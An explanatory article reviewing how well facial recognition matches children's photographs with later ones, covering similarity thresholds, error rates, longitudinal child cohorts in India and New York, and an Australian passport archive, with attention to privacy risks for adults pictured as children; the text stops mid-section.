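# Facial recognition from childhood to adulthood: how well it works and what it means for privacy

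## How a system compares a child's face with an older one

Facial recognition automatically compares faces in photographs or video to determine whether they belong to the same person. People use it to unlock phones and pass through airport gates, and police forces use it to search stored pictures for a suspect or a missing child. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Takeo Kanade wrote the first fully automatic system about fifty years ago, when he was a doctoral student. His program located landmarks such as the corner of the mouth and compared their positions. Since the mid-2010s the field has relied on neural networks, programs that learn from very large numbers of examples, and error rates have fallen steeply.

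Developers designed most of this technology for adults. Children are harder to recognize because their faces are still growing, and they also raise a separate privacy question. Parents, schools and sports clubs post photographs of children online, often with their names, and in ten or fifteen years those children will be adults. If software can match the adult's face with the child's, an old picture may lead a stranger to a name, school or family that the adult never chose to publish.

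### From photograph to score

To check whether a school portrait of a seven-year-old girl and a snapshot of a twenty-year-old woman show the same person, a system first uses a detection program to find the face in each picture. The program marks points such as the eyes, then turns and scales the image so that those points fall in standard places. Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, used a common detector called MTCNN and shrank every face to 112 by 112 pixels. Bahmani and Schuckers (2022), in *Face Recognition In Children*, cropped very tightly to keep the background from affecting the result.

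Errors can start when a system crops the face from a photo. Singh and Schuckers tested several cropping tools in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, and the one in OpenCV, a popular free software library, worked well for adults but less well for children.

Next, a neural network converts the small square into a list of numbers called a template, or embedding. MagFace, the network that Hossain and Schuckers used, produces 512 numbers. FaceNet, an older network, produced 128 in the version that Deb, Nain and Jain tested in *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017). The list is useful because two photographs of one person tend to yield similar lists, although no single number stands for the length of the nose or the width of the mouth.

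The software then measures how similar. Deb and colleagues used cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow and depends only on the angle between the two arrows:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

For templates of two numbers, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in almost the same direction. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. The calculation is the same for templates of 512 numbers.

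The network learns to produce useful templates through training. Developers give it pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of them, to raise the similarity score when both photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network can compute a template for any face, including faces that were not in the training photographs.

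### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Each program scores similarity on its own scale, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing that scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests this software, gives the scores of four commercial programs for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A program from 2025 scored the pair at 0.4118, which is a strong match on its scale because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score that high. A program from 2014 gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one pair of strangers in 500 scores that high on its scale.

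The system reports that two photos show the same person if their score is at or above a threshold, and different people if it is below. The system's owner sets the threshold, and Grother stresses that this is a policy choice about which mistakes are worse.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Ten pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, score 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.49, 0.41 and 0.33. Ten other pairs, each showing two different people, score 0.50, 0.46, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02.

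| Threshold | Same-person pairs matched | Same-person pairs missed | Different-person pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.55 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The true accept rate (TAR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system matches. The false accept rate (FAR), which NIST and others call the false match rate, is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly matches. Because the two sets of scores overlap, every threshold produces some errors. At a threshold of 0.45, the system misses 20% of same-person pairs and wrongly matches 20% of different-person pairs. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two errors are equally frequent, here 20%.

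Real systems run at far lower false accept rates, but they still face a trade-off between false matches and misses. Bahmani and Schuckers tested MagFace on photographs of the same schoolchildren taken three years apart. At a threshold of 0.453, one pair of strangers in a thousand matched and the TAR was 94.9%. Raising the threshold to 0.549 cut false matches to one pair in ten thousand, but the TAR fell to 84.7%, so misses rose from 51 to 153 per thousand true pairs. The same change added fewer misses when the children had less time to grow, raising them from 18 to 31 for photographs six months apart.

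A true accept rate therefore means little without the false accept rate beside it. The EER combines both into one number, which makes it useful for comparing models. Hossain and Schuckers found that MagFace's EER on schoolchildren rose from 1.18% at a gap of six months to 2.49% at three years. But the EER is a poor guide to a system in use. At an EER of 2.49%, about one stranger in forty would match, which is too many for a border gate or a police search.

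The acceptable false accept rate (FAR) depends on the task. Verification is a one-to-one check, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Identification is a one-to-many search, comparing one photograph (the probe) with every photograph in a stored collection (the gallery). A FAR of one in a thousand may be tolerable at a passport gate, but in a search of a million faces it would return about a thousand strangers.

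Identification can also be run in two ways. The owner can set the system to return only candidates who score above a threshold, which often means none. Or the system can return a fixed number of candidates, say the best eight, whatever their scores, for a person to look through. A childhood picture that scores too low to count as a match may still rank third in such a list. Testers report a miss rate, the share of searches for somebody in the gallery that fail to return that person, and this rate depends on which way they ran the search.

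### Young faces and changing faces

Age and ageing cause separate problems when a system compares children's faces. Young faces resemble each other more than adult faces do, so photographs of two different children score higher, even if they were taken on the same day. A child's face also changes as they grow, so two photographs of the same person score lower. Grother lists children and long-term ageing as separate items among the errors that remain in 2026.

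According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the chance that a random person can unlock someone's phone is less than one in a million, but it is higher for children under 13, whose distinct features may not have fully developed. In 2019, NIST found more false positives among children and the elderly across many products, according to its executive summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces. Better cameras would not fix this, because false matches come mainly from real anatomical likeness and occur in pristine images, whereas missed matches depend heavily on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

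Bahmani and Schuckers recount an earlier test of a commercial program whose threshold gave a false match rate of 0.1% among adults. At the same threshold, the rate was 1.3% among four-year-olds, 1% at age five and 0.7% at age six. So when a study uses one threshold for everyone and reports true accept rates by age, the results for the youngest children may look better than they are, because the system also accepts more strangers in that group.

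Both effects are worst in babies. For *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026) photographed thirty children under three over about two years. At an FAR of 0.1%, the TAR was 30.7% for infants up to six months old and 64.7% for children aged two and a half to three. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact figures, but the improvement with age fits the other evidence.

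Ngan and Grother (2014), in *Automated Facial Age Estimation*, argue that accuracy depends on the person's age in both photographs, not only on the time between them, so five years affect accuracy differently at different ages. It also depends on the person, since some faces change faster than others. Time alone cannot explain their results for visa photographs, in which younger people were harder to recognise even though babies had the shortest average gap of any group, 1.6 years against 3.9 for children of nine to thirteen. To separate the effects of age and time, Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers (2024), in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*, sorted pairs of photographs by enrolment age, meaning the child's age in the earlier picture, and separately by age gap. Accuracy fell as the gap widened in every age band, but the decline did not follow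 a consistent order from younger to older.

### What growth does to the face

After the age of about twenty, a face changes mostly in the skin and soft tissue. A child's skull is still growing, and different parts grow at different rates. Singh and Schuckers measured this in photographs from the Young Face Aging collection, for which researchers at Clarkson University in New York State photographed local schoolchildren every six months. They divided the length of the nose in pixels by the distance between the eyes, so that the ratio would not depend on how close the child stood to the camera. This ratio rises with age, so the nose grows faster than the gap between the eyes. Singh and Schuckers also found significant growth between the ages of 4 and 16 in the features they measured, including the mouth and chin.

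That change would directly alter the measurements made by a program like Kanade's, which compared the positions of landmarks. A modern network doesn't measure the nose, but it computes its template from the same pixels, so the template changes when the face's proportions do. Researchers call this template drift. Bahmani and Schuckers estimated that for schoolchildren, the average MagFace score of a true pair started near 0.745 and dropped by about 0.033 for each year between the photographs. For adults in a comparable collection of controlled photographs, it dropped by about 0.011 a year, a third as fast.

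If that line is extended, the average child's score falls to the stricter threshold, 0.549, after about six years and to the looser one, 0.453, after about nine. This estimate is rough because it rests on gaps of at most three years and growth does not follow a straight line. Scores also vary around the average. After three years the average was still close to 0.65, well above both thresholds, but the stricter one missed 15% of the pairs. Some children change much faster than average, and some had worse photographs.

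Training may make matters worse. A network learns to ignore differences among photographs of the same person, such as lighting, expression or a beard. Academic developers mostly train on pictures of celebrities, and FaceNet's training set held ten million images of about 100,000 of them. Few of those people probably appeared in it both before and after their skulls finished growing, so the network had few examples from which to learn the differences that growth produces. Deb and colleagues attributed FaceNet's poor performance on children, a TAR of 43.87% at an FAR of 0.01%, to its adult training faces. When they trained it further on 3,294 photographs of other children, the TAR rose to 57.7%.

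That is decent evidence that the training faces matter, but they cannot be the whole explanation. MagFace was trained on a cleaned-up version of the same celebrity collection, and on the Clarkson schoolchildren it reached 93.3% at that FAR, compared with 70.8% for FaceNet. The design of the network made a large difference even though the two systems were trained on much the same adult faces.

A system may compare a child with the same child a few years older, a child with the adult that child became, or an adult with the same adult years later, and these comparisons differ in difficulty. Bahmani and Schuckers ran the same models on all three, at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.01%. The strongest model on adults, ArcFace-Focal, matched 98.9% of true pairs of adults up to five years apart, 85.4% of pairs of schoolchildren up to three years apart, and 29.7% of pairs made up of a childhood picture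 and an adult one. MagFace, the best on schoolchildren, matched 24.2% of the child-to-adult pairs.

Growth does not account for the entire drop, because the child-to-adult pairs came from uncontrolled photographs and the other two sets from carefully posed ones. In a collection of uncontrolled pictures, mostly of adults, with gaps of up to ninety years, ArcFace-Focal matched 68.1%. Uncontrolled photographs and long gaps evidently reduce accuracy a great deal even when most of the faces are adult, and childhood appears to reduce it a good deal more. The models tested were also freely available ones from 2022 or earlier. Even so, a good result on schoolchildren photographed a few years apart is very weak evidence that a system could find the same people as adults.

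### Two directions of search, and two uses of a photograph

Privacy risk depends on who is searching and what they already have. Someone with a current photograph of an adult, perhaps a colleague or a date, might search for other pictures of the same face. If the gallery includes old family albums, the search may find pictures of the adult as a child, which may also reveal a home town, siblings or a stay in a children's ward. The searcher often already knows the adult's name and can use it to rule out wrong matches.

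A search can also start with a picture of an unknown adult, such as a face in a crowd or at a demonstration, and look for a name in a gallery that holds a named childhood photograph. The searcher has nothing to check the result against. A miss leaves the adult anonymous, and a false match gives the adult somebody else's name. A given pair of pictures gets the same score in either search direction, but the harm from each kind of error is quite different. In this direction, a named childhood photograph is most dangerous when it is the only named picture of the person in the gallery. If the gallery also holds a recent named picture, say from an employer's website, the childhood one adds little, because the recent one will match far more easily.

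Albums can make it easier to link an adult's face to childhood photographs. In Grother's description, a gallery ties each face to arbitrary information, which might be a name or only a place and a date. An account that holds photographs of a girl at five, ten and seventeen also ties them to one another. A search with her face at twenty-five needs to match only the last photograph to find the earlier ones, so the software doesn't have to match her adult face with her face at five or ten.

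A photograph may be stored in a gallery, where a search can return it, used as training data to help set the network's parameters, or both. Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, claims to have collected more than 70 billion images. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it unlikely that the company trains on them all, given the cost and the shrinking benefit of adding more, and most of them probably serve as the gallery. A trained network works on faces that were not in its training data, so a person can be easy to find without having been in any training set. Removing one child's picture from the training data would therefore not make that child harder to find in any gallery that holds it. Training on a million children's faces could also make a network better at matching other children, including those whose parents never published a picture, even if none of the training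 images went into a gallery.

The same file can serve both purposes, and whoever holds the copy decides which. Templates from one network don't work with another, so an owner who wants to switch to better software needs the original photographs to compute new templates. An owner who has kept the photographs can apply each improvement in the software to every face already stored. In Grother's example, both programs from 2014 failed to match the two Lennon photographs, while those from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

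## Studies that photographed the same children for years

To learn how long a child's photograph remains useful for recognition, researchers can run a longitudinal study, photographing the same children repeatedly over several years. They know who each child is and when each picture was taken, and they can keep the camera, lighting and pose nearly the same, so most of the difference between two pictures comes from the child. Comparing a group of five-year-olds with a different group of ten-year-olds is quicker, but the groups may differ in ways unrelated to growth. Longitudinal studies are harder to carry out because measuring change over eight years takes eight years, families move away in the meantime, and the collections stay small.

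Researchers built these collections mostly to keep track of vaccinations or to find missing and trafficked children, so they count a match between an old photograph and a new one as a success. The same match harms an adult who would rather not be found through childhood pictures.

### Infants and toddlers

One of the earliest collections began in a paediatrician's office at a hospital in Agra, India. *Biometrics for Child Vaccination and Welfare* (Jain, Arora and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers took thumbprints and 810 face photographs of 206 children aged 0 to 4 over three days in March 2015. Clinics needed a way to tell which child had already received which vaccine. Parents signed a consent form and received rice, lentils, sugar and a toy. The team used iPhones and, with a queue outside the door, did not try to control lighting, pose or expression. Some children cried because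 they expected an injection. The researchers considered fingerprints more promising and, in a table of their own opinions, rated the persistence of the face as low.

They planned three more rounds by March 2016. This was very likely the start of the collection called NITL (newborns, infants and toddlers, longitudinal), because Jain and Lacey Best-Rowden worked on both. In *Automatic face recognition of newborns, infants, and toddlers*, Best-Rowden, Hoole and Jain (2016) tested commercial software on NITL's 3,144 photographs of 314 children aged 0 to 4, whom the team followed for a year at most. According to the summary in *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition*, the software matched 47.93% of true pairs six months apart at a FAR of 0.1%. Singh and colleagues write that it did well on pictures from a single session and much worse across sessions, and they cite a TAR of 60.94%, apparently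 for children aged three to five. The NITL researchers suggested that recognition might be feasible for children enrolled at three or older.

Ten years later, face recognition had hardly improved for babies. Hossain and colleagues took 630 pictures of thirty children over seven sessions at a laboratory and a local hospital. An operator held the camera, and the smallest children sat on a parent's lap. All four networks in the test matched more than 90% of true pairs from the same session, but this is weak evidence because pictures from one sitting are sometimes near-duplicates. At the first follow-up, up to four months after enrolment, the best network, MagFace, had a TAR of 47.55% at a FAR of 0.1%, about the same as commercial software had achieved on NITL in 2016.

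Accuracy kept falling as the children grew. For babies enrolled before six months of age, MagFace's true accept rate dropped from 30.7% to 14.9% after 20 to 24 months. For children enrolled at two and a half to three years, it dropped from 64.7% to 51.1%. These figures are rough because each age group had about five children.

MagFace's 51.1% match rate for infants is far below its result for schoolchildren. Clarkson University, where most of the infant study's team works, also runs the school cohort that supplied much of the evidence on template drift. In that cohort, MagFace matched 97.8% of true pairs up to two years apart for children who enrolled at three to five. A few months of extra age cannot explain the gap. The schoolchildren sat still and looked into the camera. The threshold for a FAR of 0.1% was also probably higher in the infant test, because every stranger was another infant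 and very young faces resemble each other. The infant results therefore combine the effect of growth with the difficulty of photographing a baby, and they probably understate how well software would do with a few good portraits.

### The Indian collections

*Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* covers older children, using the Children Longitudinal Face (CLF) set. Researchers from Michigan State University and Malaviya National Institute of Technology in Jaipur assembled the set from 3,682 photographs of 919 children aged 2 to 18, about four of each child, taken over an average of 4.2 years. The pictures were small, at 354 by 472 pixels. Some children wore scarves, caps, spectacles or bandages, and some faces filled much less of the frame than others. Two-thirds of the children were boys.

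The team compared each child's earliest picture with every later one, which gave 2,763 pairs of pictures of the same child. It set its thresholds using 3.38 million comparisons between different children. The team tested a commercial program, a version of FaceNet that it had trained further on other children's faces, and a combination that added their scores.

| Program | TAR after 1 year | TAR after 3 years |
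|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 81.94% | 49.33% |
| FaceNet, further trained | 83.77% | 59.80% |
| Both scores added | 90.18% | 73.33% |

These figures are for a FAR of 0.1%. At 0.01%, the combined result fell from 80.56% to 53.33%. Adding the scores helped because the two programs made partly different mistakes.

The researchers then modelled how a child's score changes. They gave each child a straight line:

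score = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × years + error

Here a is the typical score at the start and b the typical change per year, while aᵢ and bᵢ are child i's departures from them. The score of a child with a large negative bᵢ falls faster than most. The model separates steady differences between children from changes within one child, which a simple average over all pairs would mix together. The researchers expressed the scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores of true pairs spread, so that they could compare programs with different scales.

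Scores typically fell each year by 0.2234 standard deviations for the commercial program, 0.2180 for FaceNet and 0.2444 for the combination. At those rates, a score drops by a full standard deviation in 4.1 to 4.6 years. The similar rates suggest that the cause lies more in the children's faces than in any one program. The team estimated that the programs could verify 80% of the children for two to two and a half years at a FAR of 0.1%. In an earlier study of adults that the team cites, the scores of 99% of people stayed above a stricter threshold for ten and a half years.

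The CLF team's search results are harder to believe. The combined program searched all 919 enrolment pictures and ranked the right child first in 77.86% of searches at one year and 75.39% at seven. The researchers concluded that finding missing children was feasible over seven years. But the same program had lost 17 points in verification between the first year and the third, so a loss of two or three points over six years is implausible. The seven-year figure may include all searches with gaps of up to seven years. Also, few children can have had pictures seven years apart, since that was the longest span in the set.

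Later work on Indian children showed that much of the weakness in the CLF results came from the software. Deb, Aggarwal and Jain (2019), in *Finding Missing Children*, used a set of 9,196 people aged 2 to 20 and reported a TAR of 89.96% for a commercial program at a FAR of 0.1%, against 37.74% for FaceNet without further training. The 89.96% figure combines short and long gaps between photographs. Chandaliya, Akhtar and Nain (2021), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Mask and No-Mask on Child Face Recognition*, enlarged CLF to 26,258 photographs of 7,473 children aged 2 to 18 and sorted the pairs into six gaps, which Singh and colleagues describe as running from one year to six. The researchers focused mainly on face masks but also ran every test on bare faces.

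| Program | TAR, shortest gap | TAR, third gap | TAR, longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 89.57% | 73.33% | 43.31% |
| PFE | 99.76% | 99.03% | 90.96% |
| ArcFace | 99.78% | 99.57% | 96.48% |
| Commercial | 99.86% | 99.65% | 97.48% |

All of these results are at a FAR of 0.1%. PFE and ArcFace are academic networks newer than FaceNet. The three better programs perform almost equally at the shortest gap, and differences appear only as the children grow. The result for the longest gap is based on 598 pairs, compared with 5,113 for the shortest, but 598 is still a reasonable sample.

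Chandaliya and colleagues also used the children's earliest pictures as a gallery and searched it with their later ones. At the longest gap, the commercial program ranked the right child first in 96.99% of searches. FaceNet verified only 43.31% of those pairs but ranked the right child first in 61.20% of searches, because a picture can rank first with a score too low to count as a match. The test was easy because the child was always in the gallery, which held thousands of faces rather than millions. Even so, it is the best evidence from any of these cohorts that a clear picture of a schoolchild can be used to identify the same child several years later.

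Boys seemed harder to recognize than girls in both Indian sets. With the CLF model, boys' scores fell faster, and its researchers suspected facial hair and later puberty. In the larger set, FaceNet matched 31.95% of boys and 52.69% of girls at the longest gap, but the commercial program did slightly better on boys, 97.92% to 96.51%. In the Clarkson cohort, Singh and Schuckers report 94.87% for boys and 95.80% for girls. The difference between the sexes looks like another weakness of older software.

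To protect the children's privacy, neither Michigan State nor Jaipur has released the CLF photographs. The team offered other researchers FaceNet's similarity scores instead. Because outsiders cannot run newer networks on the old photographs, it is hard to tell how much of the progress since 2017 comes from better software and how much from easier photographs.

### Eight years of school photographs

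The cohort with the best-controlled pictures is Clarkson's Young Face Aging collection (YFA), which began in 2016. Each year the researchers added children aged three to five from local schools. Every six months they seated each child in a lit classroom and took at least two frontal pictures with a high-resolution camera while the child kept a neutral expression. Annotators later removed very blurred pictures and awkward poses. Some families declined to give a birth date, so the team estimated those children's ages from their school grade.

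Bahmani and Schuckers published the first results in 2022, comparing several networks on the same pictures of 231 children aged 3 to 14, with gaps of up to three years. At a FAR of 0.1%, FaceNet matched 95.8% of true pairs taken six months apart and 76.0% of those taken three years apart. MagFace fell only from 98.2% to 94.9%, so the two were close at six months, but at three years FaceNet missed nearly five times as many true pairs. ArcFace was the weakest of the four leading networks at six months, with 87.6%, but at three years it still matched 81.1%, more than FaceNet. A network's accuracy on recent photographs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on old ones.

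The newest result from the cohort, by Hossain and Schuckers in January 2026, covers the same three-year span. They tested on a fifth of the children, all excluded from training. MagFace's equal error rate rose at every six-month step, but further training on children's faces cut the three-year rate from 2.49% to below 1%.

The main source for long gaps between photographs is Singh and colleagues, who by November 2023 had 3,831 photographs of 330 children aged 3 to 18. They used only MagFace, with a single threshold of 0.45, which gave a false accept rate of 0.1% over the whole collection. Each cell in the table below gives the true accept rate for one enrolment age and one gap, with the number of children in brackets.

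| Age at enrolment | 0.5–2 years later | 2.5–4 years later | 4.5–6 years later | 6.5–8 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 97.8% (88) | 96.3% (65) | 86.7% (55) | 63.1% (20) |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% (133) | 95.2% (82) | 85.9% (63) | 80.2% (43) |
| 7.5–9 | 98.3% (161) | 95.7% (99) | 85.7% (88) | 65.6% (51) |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% (141) | 95.4% (112) | 88.7% (89) | 75.5% (39) |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% (114) | 95.8% (65) | 89.2% (41) | 72.2% (4) |
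| Average | 98.52% | 95.68% | 87.24% | 71.32% |

The average miss rates are 1.5%, 4.3%, 12.8% and 28.7%. A steady fall in match scores is enough to make misses rise faster over time, so this pattern does not mean that the children's faces changed faster in the later years. While the average score is far above the threshold, only the few children with unusually low scores fall below it. As the average gets closer to the threshold, each further drop puts a larger share of the group below it. The straight line that Bahmani and Schuckers fitted to the first three years predicts the pattern fairly well. The average would reach the threshold after about nine years, when roughly half of the pairs would fail, so a TAR of 71% at 6.5 to 8 years is about what one would expect.

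### How firm the eight-year figure is

The 71.32% is a plain average of the five rows, so the row with four children counts as much as the row with fifty-one. Weighting the rows by the number of children changes little, giving 71.9%. Singh and colleagues gave each cell a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true rate. For the four children in the bottom row, that range is only 69.4% to 75.1%. This is too narrow to hold for children in general, because one child who changed faster or slower than the rest could move the result by up to 25 points.

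The trouble is probably how Singh and colleagues computed the intervals. They used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, recalculating the result each time and seeing how much it varies. The choice of what to draw matters a great deal, because two pictures from each session give several pairs per child, and those pairs tend to succeed or fail together because they show the same growing face. The CLF team drew whole children. Singh and colleagues do not say what they drew, but it was almost certainly not whole children, because all twenty intervals are about as wide as a thousand independent comparisons would produce, whether they are based on 4 children or 161.

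A rough correction assumes that all of a child's pairs succeed or fail together, which overstates the uncertainty but sets an outer limit. For the twenty children who enrolled at three to five, this widens the range at the longest gap from the published 60.2%–66.1% to about 42%–84%. Children who enrolled at 5.5 to 7 did best at that gap, with 80.2%, but their advantage could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues took the differences between rows as a sign of the complexity of ageing and suggested tailored approaches for different ages, but the data do not support going that far. Bahmani and Schuckers, who used the first three years of data from the same cohort, also found no consistent effect of enrolment age across networks.

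The overall decline remains after the correction. Singh and Schuckers count 126 children with a gap in the longest band and 146 in the band before it. The rows of the table add up to more because a child can enrol at several ages. On the same harsh assumption, the true average lies between about 63% and 79% for the longest gaps and between about 82% and 93% for those in the band before. These ranges do not overlap, and many of the same children are in both groups.

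Other features of the study could have made the figure too high or too low. The pictures were taken from 2016 to November 2023, so any two taken at least 6.5 years apart come from roughly the first and last years of collection. Singh and colleagues mention inconsistent lighting between sessions, and if the early sessions were worse, some of the apparent effect of growth is due to the change in photography. The team also chose MagFace because it had done best on the first three years of pictures of the same children, which slightly inflates its result. However, MagFace dates from 2021, and a newer network might do better, given how much MagFace improved on FaceNet with the same faces. The children came from one area of New York State and were mostly white, so the results may not carry over to other populations.

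The 97.8% for the youngest children in the first column is probably somewhat too high, because the single threshold wrongly matches more strangers at that age. More important for privacy, a FAR of 0.1% is a loose setting. At 0.01%, which needed a threshold of 0.56, the TAR over the whole collection fell from 95.48% to 82.25%, even though most of those pairs were photographed only a short time apart. Singh and colleagues did not report results by gap at the stricter setting, but if the trend from the first three years continued, the average score would fall below 0.56 in less than six years. Most of the pairs in the longest band would then fail.

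### Why the Indian and American results differ

For photos of children taken about six years apart, Chandaliya and colleagues report that commercial software matched 97.48% of true pairs and ArcFace matched 96.48%. The YFA average for gaps of 4.5 to 6 years is 87.24%. All three figures are at a false accept rate of 0.1%, so the Indian team missed about 3% of true pairs and the American team missed about 13%. Singh and colleagues compare their work with 98.99% for the commercial software, but that is its average over all six gaps.

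Singh and colleagues suggest ethnicity and the mix of ages as possible reasons for the difference in results. Both could contribute, but differences in the software and in how the pictures were processed seem at least as likely. With three years between photographs, ArcFace scored 81.1% on the American children and about 99.6% on the Indian children. ArcFace is a training method, so two teams using it may have different networks, training faces and cropping. Bahmani and Schuckers cropped the pictures unusually tightly, which may have suited MagFace better than ArcFace. On YFA, another network trained on the same faces, ArcFace-Focal, reached 91.6% at three years, about ten points above plain ArcFace.

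If choices of this kind can move the result by ten or even eighteen points after three years, they can also explain a ten-point difference after six. The safest reading is that, with frontal photographs and 2021 software, a six-year gap in childhood loses between 3% and 13% of true matches at this FAR. With a good program and clear pictures, the loss would be nearer 3%.

### Where the cohorts stop

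Whatever the exact rate, it applies to comparing a child's picture with one of the same child when slightly older. In YFA, the children who enrolled at three to five were at most thirteen in their last pictures, so the 63.1% does not cover all of puberty. Only the children who enrolled at about ten or later come close to adulthood, and the bottom right-hand cell, where the cohort reaches the end of school, has four children. The set that Deb, Aggarwal and Jain used includes some people up to the age of twenty, but no cohort here compares a picture of a ten-year-old with one of the same person at twenty-five.

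If MagFace's average score falls at the schoolchildren's fitted rate of 0.033 a year until eighteen and at the adults' rate of 0.011 a year after that, good pictures of the same person at ten and twenty-five would score about 0.40 on average. That is a little below the threshold of 0.45, so somewhat fewer than half of such pairs would match. If the first picture were taken at fourteen, the average would be about 0.54 and most pairs would match. This is a guess based on a straight line through three years of data, tidy photographs and one ageing network, but it suggests that a picture from secondary school exposes an adult to recognition far more than one from primary school.

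The Clarkson team could eventually test this on its own participants if it keeps photographing them after they leave school. A child who was four when the collection began in 2016 will turn eighteen in 2030.

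## Tests on passport, visa and police photographs

The school cohort studies end before the children grow up, but governments already hold photographs of the same people as children and as adults. Passport offices, visa departments and police forces photograph millions of people, often more than once, under rules about pose, lighting and expression. Researchers can find thousands of people in these archives who were photographed at both ten and twenty, without waiting ten years.

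Agencies do not publish their photo archives, so outsiders can't repeat a test or run newer software on the same faces. People have their pictures taken when they need a document or are arrested, so the gaps between pictures are irregular. The archives also do not yet reach from infancy to adulthood. In the largest one used to test software on children, the two pictures of any one person were at most thirteen years apart.

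### An Australian archive

*The Impact of Age-Related Variables on Facial Comparisons with Images of Children* (Michalski, 2017) describes that archive, which came from an Australian government agency and held several million passport-style photographs of people aged from under a month to 105. The agency supplied a random number for each person instead of a name, along with their sex, date of birth and the date of each picture. People could keep their pictures out of research by ticking a box on the application form or contacting the agency. Michalski stored the archive on a standalone computer cluster in a secure laboratory that only researchers with security clearance could enter.

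Five companies (3M, Aware, Cognitec, Morpho and NEC) lent their current software. Not all of them agreed to be named beside their results, so Michalski called the programs Algorithms A to E. A sixth program, the free OpenBR, performed too poorly to give any result at a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%.

The main test used 4.65 million photographs of children. Michalski sorted the pairs into 198 groups, one for each age from 0 to 17 in the earlier picture and each gap from 0 to 10 years. To measure false matches, the programs compared each child's earlier picture with pictures of thirty random strangers, who had the same sex and age as the child in the later picture. This is harder than using any strangers at all, because a six-year-old girl looks more like other six-year-old girls than like a middle-aged man. Michalski then gave each group its own threshold, so that 0.1% of strangers matched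 in every group. These are the true accept rates (TAR) of Algorithm E, the best program:

| Age in the earlier picture | 2 years later | 5 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | 21.5% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 77.7% | 58.5% |
| 6 | 89.3% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| 8 | 92.5% | 87.7% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 95.9% | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 94.1% | 88.1% |
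| 14 | 98.1% | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| 17 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 96.9% |

At every gap, the older the child was in the first picture, the more pairs the program matched. The Clarkson team, with a few dozen children per group, could not determine the effect of age at enrolment. Children's passports in Australia last five years, so most pairs are four or five years apart, and every group at those gaps has at least 15,000 pairs. The groups with gaps of under a year are much smaller, some with fewer than 300 pairs, and their results are erratic. Michalski noticed that at the shortest gap the miss rate fell from 11.4% at age seven to 4.8% at age eight, and suggested that the distance between the eyes stops growing in girls at about eight. But in the five-year groups, which have over 30,000 pairs each, the miss rate was 13.0% at seven and 12.3% at eight, so the drop at the shortest gap is probably mostly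 chance.

Facial recognition worked very poorly on pictures of babies. Even when both pictures were taken in the first year of life, Algorithm E matched only 26.4% of true pairs.

The right-hand column matters most for matching adults to their childhood photographs, because children who were eight or older in the first picture were adults in the second. Algorithm E matched 78.9% of 8,103 pairs of photographs taken at eight and eighteen, and 84.3% of 10,004 pairs taken at ten and twenty. Growth clearly reduces accuracy, since the program matched 96.9% of pairs taken at seventeen and twenty-seven. But a 2017 program could usually match photographs of the same person at ten and twenty, given good portraits and a permissive FAR.

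The best program did better than the Clarkson data suggest. If MagFace's average score kept falling at the fitted rate, about half of the pairs from ten to twenty would match. Three of the other commercial programs did about that well, matching 51.0%, 47.3% and 53.0%, and the remaining one matched 27.6%. The extrapolation was therefore about right for a middling program and too pessimistic for the best one. On the same faces and at the same FAR, the miss rate ranged from 16% to 72% depending on the software, a much larger difference than the one between the best program's results at ages ten and seventeen.

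These figures apply to portraits taken under passport rules, and the agency's system had already accepted every one of them. Uncontrolled pictures are far harder to match. Michalski cites a NIST test on photographs from child exploitation cases, in which the programs submitted by 2017 missed between 47% and 100% of true pairs at a FAR of 0.01%. That FAR limit is ten times stricter than the one used for the passport portraits, so the change in photography explains only part of the difference.

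### Thresholds set for adults

Few systems have a separate threshold for every age and time gap between photographs. An agency usually picks one threshold that works for adults and applies it to everybody. Michalski tested this approach on 4.6 million photographs of children and 6.4 million of adults. At the threshold where Algorithm E wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs showing different adults, it correctly matched 97.9% of pairs showing the same adult and 76.5% of pairs showing the same child. It wrongly matched 0.2% of pairs showing different children, and the other four programs wrongly matched between 0.1% and 0.6%.

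Those averages hide how much the false matches depend on age, because most of the children were well past infancy and most of the pairs were several years apart. The false match rates for children of four, five and six, which Bahmani and Schuckers recount from Michalski's work with NEC's NeoFace 3.1, apply to pictures three years apart. The program was probably Algorithm E, since the figures fit none of the other four. If so, the two sets of results can stand side by side:

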